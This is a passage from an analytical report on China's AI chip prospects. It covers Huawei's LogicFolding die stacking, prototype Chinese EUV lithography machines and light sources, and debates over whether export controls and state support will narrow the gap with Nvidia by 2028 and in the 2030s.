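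Huawei is starting with phone processors. For its first folded Kirin chip, in 2026, it reports 54% higher density, a 13% higher clock speed and 41% lower power. The chip cannot deliver the speed gain and the power saving together. Huawei measured the power saving after lowering the voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts and the clock from 2.75 to 2.5 GHz. Power rises with the clock speed and with the square of the voltage, so those changes alone would save about 39%. Huawei says folding lets the chip match its predecessor's performance at these lower settings.

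The Ascend 990, planned for 2030, will be the first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding. Epoch AI attributes the delay to the low yield of large dies. At the yields given earlier, 70% for phone dies and 12% for 800 mm² dies, both dies would work in 49% of two-layer phone stacks but only about 1% of large-die stacks. Two wafers would produce about 225 working phone stacks, or about one working large-die stack.

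This calculation applies when the factory bonds whole wafers before testing the dies. Huawei could instead test the dies first and stack only the good ones, so that only the bonding step would add losses. But placing dies one at a time is slower, and Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mostly on wafer-to-wafer bonding. Smaller dies would also reduce the losses. With 400 mm² dies, two bonded wafers would give about 18 working stacks. The same two wafers would give 50 working pairs if Huawei tested the dies and placed them side by side, so folding would still reduce output by almost two-thirds.

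Heat is the other difficulty with stacking. A phone processor uses perhaps 10 watts, or 0.07 watts per square millimetre. The Ascend 910C uses up to 700 watts over about 1,330 mm² of logic, or about 0.5 watts per square millimetre, roughly seven times as much. Stacking two such layers would double the power per square millimetre, and heat from one layer would have to pass through the other to reach the cooler.

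China is in a fairly good position to try. The memory maker YMTC already uses this kind of bonding in its products, and US export controls do not cover most of the bonding machines. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But the controls do cover some of the tools Huawei would need for three or more layers.

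Huawei aims for 400 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, which it presents as equivalent to a 1.4nm process. SemiAnalysis's counting method, which gives lower figures, puts the target at about 290 million, compared with over 500 million for a stacked Feynman in 2028. LogicFolding could make Ascend chips much better in the 2030s, but it cannot affect the 2028 comparison.

### A Chinese EUV machine

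China has built a prototype EUV machine, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Two people with knowledge of the project said a team of former ASML engineers completed it in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip when the article was published. The government wanted a working chip by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

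China's prototype EUV machine had still not produced any chips by autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware reported this in August, and The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reported the same in October.

The 2028 and 2030 dates are for the first working chips, not mass production. ASML had its first prototype in 2001 and did not reach commercial chips until 2019. A Chinese team can move faster because it knows the approach works and has parts salvaged from older ASML machines, but salvaged parts cannot supply a production line. AI Futures Project notes that each ASML machine has more than 100,000 components, and its baseline for commercial-scale Chinese EUV is the late 2030s. The mirrors are the hardest components to make. *Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that the head of Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML, puts China about 15 years behind.

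Several Chinese companies are working on the EUV light source. Langdao Silex showed a prototype in 2026 that it says produces more than 15 watts, and it hopes to commercialise it in three to five years. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts. The number of wafers a machine can expose depends heavily on the power of its light, so if a 500-watt machine could expose 200 wafers an hour, a 15-watt one would expose about six.

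The 15 watts may overstate Langdao's output relative to ASML's. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that Langdao measured the light where it is created, while ASML measures it after collection, when much of it has been lost. Western light sources delivered 10 or 11 watts between 2007 and 2012, seven to twelve years before ASML's customers sold EUV-made chips. If Langdao took as long, chips made with its light source would go on sale between 2033 and 2038. The Shenzhen project's light output is not public, so it may be further ahead.

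A second company, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November 2026. ixbt.com's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* reports that the company's founder says its prototype light source can already be used to inspect chips for defects and develop light-sensitive coatings. Both uses would help build an EUV industry, but neither involves printing chips.

Korean specialists are more sceptical than the people inside the project. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that they doubt China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said China had announced a DUV machine some years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

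### The case that analysts underrate China

Analysts have repeatedly underestimated how well Chinese engineers would work around export controls. SemiAnalysis expected a memory shortage to reduce Ascend output in 2026, but Huawei designed a chip that could use slower memory. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, shortly after the Shenzhen team had finished its prototype. Huawei then brought the 960DT forward by three quarters. Extrapolating from these episodes would mean putting less trust in forecasts that assume China's present constraints will last.

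But each of these surprises involved a design or a prototype, and mass production has been harder to speed up. In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company did not "have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China", and Huawei dropped plans for a full international launch.

Comparisons of single chips may also miss Huawei's main strength. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, argues that the "effective gap is narrowing" because of better packaging, optical networks, software and system design. This is plausible, and the effect could be large. If Huawei's customers doubled their utilisation while that of Nvidia's customers stayed the same, a 26-fold gap in peak speed would become a 13-fold gap in useful work. Huawei also plans clusters of up to 100,000 chips, but it still has to make the chips. Even on McGuire's generous assumptions, Huawei could build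 only about 600 of its 8,192-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks of 72 chips.

China has an advantage in electricity, as McGuire concedes, but it currently has too few chips for that to matter much. Huawei's Horinger data centre uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, so the 1 million H100e in Epoch AI's model for 2028 would need only about 2 gigawatts. The optimistic case for 2030 would need 25 to 38 gigawatts at the same efficiency, and less with newer chips. At that scale, abundant power could determine how quickly a country can bring its chips into use.

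State support lets Chinese companies accept yields and costs that would ruin a commercial rival. The government has offered returning chip specialists signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, and the EUV effort involves thousands of engineers. But according to McGuire, American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, and Goldman Sachs projects a ninefold difference by 2027. Subsidies help most where China has no commercial market to pay for the work, as with EUV, but they cannot remove the years of testing that EUV machines need.

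The last argument is that the controls themselves create China's substitutes. According to Alliancy's *Champions européens*, Fouquet warned in 2026 that ever-tighter restrictions would make China develop competing technology faster. ASML has a financial interest in saying so, since the MATCH Act would reduce its 2028 revenue by about 10%, by JPMorgan's estimate. The argument is still reasonable, because Chinese chipmakers have more reason to buy an inferior local machine when they cannot get a Dutch one, and local toolmakers improve by having customers. But China began recruiting chip engineers from abroad in 2019 and wants to replace foreign suppliers whatever Washington does, so relaxing the controls might not slow its programme much.

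Export controls could widen the gap in 2028 and still help to narrow it ten years later. Restrictions on memory and machinery reduce what Huawei can make in 2027 and 2028, when Chinese EUV will almost certainly contribute nothing to production. If the restrictions also lead Chinese toolmakers to progress faster, the effect would appear mostly in the 2030s.
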